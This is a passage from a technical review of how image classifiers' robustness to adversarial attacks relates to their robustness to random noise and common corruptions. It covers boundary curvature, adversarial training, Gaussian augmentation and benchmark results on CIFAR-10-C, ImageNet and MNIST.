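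Even a slight curve in the boundary would noticeably change the error rate. For a CIFAR-10 image with an error 0.1 away, a flat boundary gives an error rate of 1% in noise at σ = 0.043. If the boundary bends away from the image with an average curvature of only 0.0035 per direction, equivalent to a radius of 284, the error rate falls to about 0.5%.

Another of their measurements suggests a larger effect. For one picture, random directions within the 50-dimensional space crossed the boundary at an average distance of 0.093. For the ordinary network, at least 40% of such directions met the boundary at valid pixel values. Noise at σ = 0.05 has a length of about 0.35 within any 50-dimensional space, nearly four times the average distance to the boundary. If the noise in the other 3,022 dimensions had no effect, we might expect a large share of noisy copies to be errors. Only 1.7% were errors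 for the picture that Ford and colleagues studied at this noise scale. The rest of the noise may carry most points back to the correct side of the boundary, as it would if the errors bulge towards the picture. However, this comparison uses single pictures from two different networks.

These results make it less likely that the excess of random errors Sutton and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 came from a boundary that curves around the clean input. Overestimated attack distances, or a shift in the network's scores under strong noise, fit the results better. But Paiton and colleagues measured curvature close to the nearest errors, and long random perturbations go much farther, where the boundary may curve differently.

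The same difference in scale may explain conflicting results on adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues found that it flattens the boundary, which should bring a network closer to the half-space model. Yet in Ford and colleagues' tests, the adversarially trained network departed most from that model. At the noise scale that gives a 1% error rate, noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie about 24 times as far from the original as a flat boundary would. A boundary can be flat near the clean image and still curve around it at that distance. PGD may also have overestimated the distance to the boundary more for this network than for the others.

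*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) estimated the curvature of the boundary farther out, at distances of 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10. This range includes the typical length of noise at σ = 0.05 (2.8) and σ = 0.1 (5.5). The method uses only the network's output labels. It follows a search path from an image of another class towards the clean input and fits a circle to the boundary in the plane of each step.

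In every distance range, the estimated curvature was lower for networks trained adversarially or on noisy pictures than for ordinary ones. The same held for ImageNet at distances of 30 to 80. The flattening that Paiton and colleagues found near clean inputs therefore seems to extend much farther from them. But the circles give only the magnitude of the curvature in one plane, without its sign, so the sum over all directions remains unknown.

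## Does training against one kind of error reduce the other?

Researchers have also tested the link by training networks to make one kind of error less often and checking whether the other kind became rarer too. The two standard methods are Gaussian data augmentation, which adds Gaussian noise to the training pictures, and adversarial training, which perturbs them with an attack such as PGD.

### What the theory predicts

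Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of a picture at σ = 0.1. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is then at most 0.233. No training method can raise this median to 0.4 unless the noise error rate falls to about 3 in 100,000 or lower. A large increase in the median distance therefore requires fewer errors in noise, but a network whose median is below the limit can make a small gain without reducing its noise error rate. The medians that Ford and colleagues measured were close to the limit, which leaves little room for such gains if PGD found most of the nearest errors.

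Reducing errors in noise does not necessarily move the nearest error farther away, because the remaining errors may stay where they were. For clean inputs, only the flat-boundary formula predicts that robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial examples rise together, and it can fail if training changes the shape of the boundary.

Even with a flat boundary, the two quantities change at very different rates, as this table shows for noise at σ = 0.05.

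| Distance to the nearest error | Noise error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.3% |
| 0.12 | 0.8% |
| 0.15 | 0.13% |
| 0.20 | 0.003% |

Doubling the distance to the boundary from 0.1 to 0.2 makes errors in noise about 700 times rarer, while halving the error rate from 2.3% increases that distance only to 0.114. We should therefore expect adversarial training to greatly reduce errors in noise, and training in noise to help only a little against attacks.

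### Results on corrupted pictures

Ford and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, which applies many kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. The table gives the accuracy of three networks. The noise scale in Gaussian augmentation varied between 0 and 0.1. The average covers 15 corruptions but leaves out Gaussian noise.

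| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gaussian augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on images with shot noise, which makes pictures grainy. This fits the prediction, though shot noise is not exactly Gaussian. Gaussian augmentation made the network more robust to PGD attacks, but less so than adversarial training did. Training with stronger noise, at scales up to 0.4, lowered average accuracy to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network.

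Both methods made performance on fog and contrast much worse. The inequality doesn't rule this out, because it concerns Gaussian noise, which is equally strong in every direction. Fog and loss of contrast change all the pixels in a coordinated way.

Ford and colleagues also found that results on the ImageNet version of the benchmark depend on how the pictures are stored. A network trained on noise classified 57% of pictures correctly under the most severe Gaussian noise when the researchers added the noise directly. It got only 10% right on the published files, which store the noisy pictures as compressed JPEGs, even though people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

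### Why fog and contrast become harder

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains the mixed results by spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies making up its broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies making up its fine detail. Natural pictures consist mostly of low frequencies, and fog and changes in contrast mainly alter these. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has far more fine detail than a natural picture.

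Yin and colleagues added single wave patterns, each with an L2 norm of 4, to CIFAR-10 pictures. The ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation made networks much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest. When they added noise with a norm of 8 that contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

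A linear classifier shows why both methods would have this effect. The distance from an input x₀ to the boundary is f(x₀)/‖w‖, so both methods favour a large score from small weights. Natural pictures differ most at low frequencies, so small weights are enough to separate the classes there, while faint detail would require large weights to produce the same score. Training therefore shifts weight towards low frequencies, which makes the score more sensitive to large changes at those frequencies, such as fog.

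Frequency is only part of the explanation. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same strength at each frequency as fog, its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can fairly easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the content of natural pictures.

Training on a more varied set of pictures avoided most of the damage. AutoAugment, an automatically chosen mixture of image transformations, averaged 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 83% for Gaussian augmentation, 81% for adversarial training and 77% for ordinary training. It improved accuracy on every corruption but one, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes. But on images with shot noise it reached only 78%, against 92% for Gaussian augmentation, so a high average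 on the benchmark is weak evidence of accuracy in noise.

### Disputes about adversarial training

The claim that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated also rests on averages. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) made this claim in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* They trained networks to sort ImageNet pictures into five broad groups of animals, and scored each network by its accuracy on perturbed pictures divided by its accuracy on clean ones. Over ten common perturbations, the ordinary network averaged 0.85, and four adversarially trained networks each averaged 0.84 or 0.85.

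| Perturbation | Ordinary training | Four adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Shifting the picture | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.83 |

The gains and losses cancel out. In Gaussian noise, the only perturbation for which the inequality makes a prediction, all four networks did better.

The results in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) are harder to reconcile with the link. With adversarial training, average accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark fell from 39.2% to 29.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for a ResNet-152. On images with Gaussian noise, accuracy fell from 29.3% to 20.5% for the ResNet-50 but barely changed for the ResNet-152, from 35.7% to 35.2%.

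The drop for the ResNet-50 comes partly from its lower accuracy on clean pictures, about 60% instead of 75%, but it also did slightly worse in noise relative to its clean accuracy. The noise was very strong, with σ between 0.08 and 0.38, and the ordinary networks already failed on about two thirds of the noisy pictures. When more than half of the noisy copies of a picture are errors, their median distance to an error is zero, and the inequality gives no further information. Rusak and colleagues also used the JPEG files, so compression may have affected the results. Their experiment shows that adversarial training does not always help in strong noise, but it does not test the prediction for small distances.

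The size of the perturbations used in training also matters. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks with several limits on the change to each pixel value. Ordinary training gave 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training with the usual limit of 8/255 gave 73.8%, but a limit of 1/255 gave 82.7%. They explain that larger perturbations reduce accuracy on clean pictures, which also lowers accuracy on corrupted ones. Earlier studies that found no benefit had used adversarially trained networks without tuning this limit.

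Accuracy rose to 83.4% with an ℓ2 limit of only 0.1, even though the benchmark's corruptions are typically about ten times as long or longer. The flat-boundary formula explains how this can happen for noise, because moving the boundary by a tenth of a unit can remove most of the errors caused by much longer noise. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger pictures in 100 classes, the best ℓ2 limit raised accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

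Later methods beat the 81.2% accuracy that Ford and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10-C. Kireev and colleagues reached 89.6% by combining AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each picture, with a form of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal layers. On the ImageNet benchmark, Rusak and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 52.6% by training it on artistically restyled pictures and on noise that a second network had learned to make as harmful as possible. These figures date from 2020 and 2021. Paiton and colleagues (2026) confirmed that adversarial training moves errors away from clean inputs, but their measurements do not cover noise.

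### Does training in noise protect against attacks?

Even networks trained on noisy images still make errors on noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for each of several noise scales and tested each one at the scale used in its training.

| Noise scale σ | Accuracy on noisy training pictures | Accuracy on noisy test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
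| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

At σ = 0.15, the network misclassified almost no noisy versions of pictures it had trained on, but it misclassified 22.5% of noisy test pictures. For a test picture with exactly this error rate, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.11 of an error. Ford and colleagues compare this gap between training and test pictures with a finding by Schmidt and colleagues that robustness to attacks also does not fully carry over from one to the other.

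Kireev and colleagues identified another weakness of noise training. Noise at a fixed scale lies in a thin shell around the clean picture, so training on it controls the average loss in the shell but not closer to the picture. They trained a network only on pictures with noise at σ = 0.05, which has a typical length of 2.77. The network's average loss was lowest for noise slightly weaker than this, and it rose as the noise became weaker or stronger from there. Adversarial training did not have this problem, because it searches a whole ball around the picture for the worst point.

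A simple remedy was to add noise to only half of the images in each training batch. With the best noise scale for each method, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on clean images from 92.5% to 93.2%. Rusak and colleagues used the same mixture, with σ = 0.5, to retrain an ordinary ResNet-50. Its accuracy on ImageNet corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

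Laugros and colleagues found that training on common perturbations gave no protection against attacks. Training a network on all ten of their perturbations raised its score in Gaussian noise from 0.81 to 0.96. Against attacks that used the network's own gradients, it scored between 0.01 and 0.08, about the same as the ordinary network.

But these attacks were too strong to reveal a moderate improvement. They could change every pixel value by 0.005 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that allows a total change with an ℓ2 length of 1.9 to 19. If training had moved the nearest error from a distance of 0.2 to 0.4, the attacks would have succeeded just as often.

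Rusak and colleagues used much weaker attacks, with an ℓ2 length of at most about 0.12, and did find a gain. They also measured the length of Gaussian noise needed to change a network's answer. The third network in the table was trained on noise from a separate network, which had learned to make the noise as harmful as possible while treating every pixel independently. The last column is calculated from the accuracies with and without the attack.

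| Training of the ResNet-50 | Median length of Gaussian noise that causes an error | Accuracy under attack | Correct pictures with an error found within 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 41.1% | 45% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 49.0% | 35% |
| Learned noise | 136.7 | 50.1% | 34% |
| Adversarial | not measured | 58.1% | 4% |

Gaussian augmentation nearly doubled the tolerance to noise and somewhat reduced the number of pictures with a very close error. Training on learned noise nearly doubled the tolerance again but hardly changed that number. If all the boundaries were flat, the distance to the nearest error would have grown in proportion to the noise tolerance, so much of the second gain probably came from changes far from the clean pictures. Adversarial training removed most of the close errors but reduced accuracy on clean pictures to 60.5%.

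Sutton and colleagues concluded that even strong noise in training does little to prevent attacks. They trained networks on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and added noise, drawn at random from either a cube or a ball, to every training picture. The next table shows their test results for noise from a ball, averaged over nine pairs.

| Maximum noise length in training | Accuracy | Correct pictures that the attack could change | Average length of successful attacks |
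|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 3.2 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.51 |
| 16 | 88.1% | 93.0% | 0.87 |
| 32 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 0.99 |

The share of pictures open to attack is a coarse measure because it counts any error up to 5 away in the direction of a single gradient. Ford and colleagues found an error 0.12 from a CIFAR-10 picture, so errors could move many times farther away without changing this share. The average length of the attacks is more informative, and it also shows no clear benefit. It rises with the strength of the noise, but only the strongest noise gives a higher average than training without noise. Sutton and colleagues point out that even this rise may be misleading, because a less accurate network gets the pictures close to the boundary wrong first, and those pictures then drop out of the average.

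The fall from 0.91 to 0.51 with the weakest noise may mean that errors moved closer, or that training with noise made the gradient a better guide to the nearest error, so that the same attack found shorter perturbations. A stronger attack, such as PGD with several starting points, could distinguish between these explanations. The loss of accuracy may be partly avoidable, since Sutton and colleagues added noise to every picture, whereas Kireev and colleagues did better when they added it to only half.

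### Noise as a check on defences

Training in noise is a weak defence, but testing in noise can expose defences that only hide their gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several such defences designed for ImageNet networks. Some simplify or clean the picture before classifying it, for example by JPEG compression, by using fewer brightness levels or by removing noise. Another resizes the picture at random and pads its edges. Athalye and colleagues had shown in 2018 that these defences do not make networks more robust to attacks. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise either, whereas a network trained on noise at scales up to 0.4 did better.

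Yin and colleagues found that the ordinary network was sensitive to almost all frequencies, which helps explain why JPEG compression fails. Compression removes fine detail, which its advocates assumed makes up most of an adversarial perturbation, but an attacker can use the frequencies that survive.

The noise test that Ford and colleagues recommend needs only random samples and the network's outputs, so a defence cannot pass it by hiding its gradients. As far as they knew, a third party had confirmed the reported robustness of only one defence, Mądry and colleagues' implementation of adversarial training.

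A defence that works can also fail the check. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel value. Ford and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network on several kinds of random change.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise | 81.4% | 27.5% |
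| Noise in the 100 directions in which digits vary most | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The adversarially trained network is robust because it applies a threshold to each pixel. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black (0) or white (1). If a network treats everything below 0.5 as black and everything above as white, a change of 0.3 to such a pixel has no effect. This defence works only for digits and similar pictures, because ordinary photographs contain many intermediate values.

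Gaussian noise has no fixed limit on how much it changes each pixel. At σ = 0.3, it pushes a black or white pixel past the halfway point with a probability of 4.8%, so the threshold flips about 37 of a digit's 784 pixels between black and white. The network was not trained on such flips, and its low accuracy in pepper noise, which completely changes scattered pixels, shows that it handles them badly.

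This result is consistent with the isoperimetric inequality. At σ = 0.3, the ordinary network's average error rate was 3.1%. For a digit with that error rate, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most 0.56. For a digit with the adversarially trained network's average rate of 21.8%, the limit is 0.23. Adversarial training had protected the clean digits, but not the noisy ones, against small changes to each pixel.

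Rusak and colleagues found the same weakness on MNIST-C, a corruption benchmark for digits. With impulse noise, which also changes scattered pixels completely, the network by Mądry and colleagues classified 55% of the digits correctly, compared with 96% for an ordinary network of the same design. A network trained on attacks with a limited ℓ2 length got 97% right, compared with 96% for its ordinary counterpart. An ℓ2 attack can concentrate its whole change in a few pixels, so a threshold gives less protection against it.
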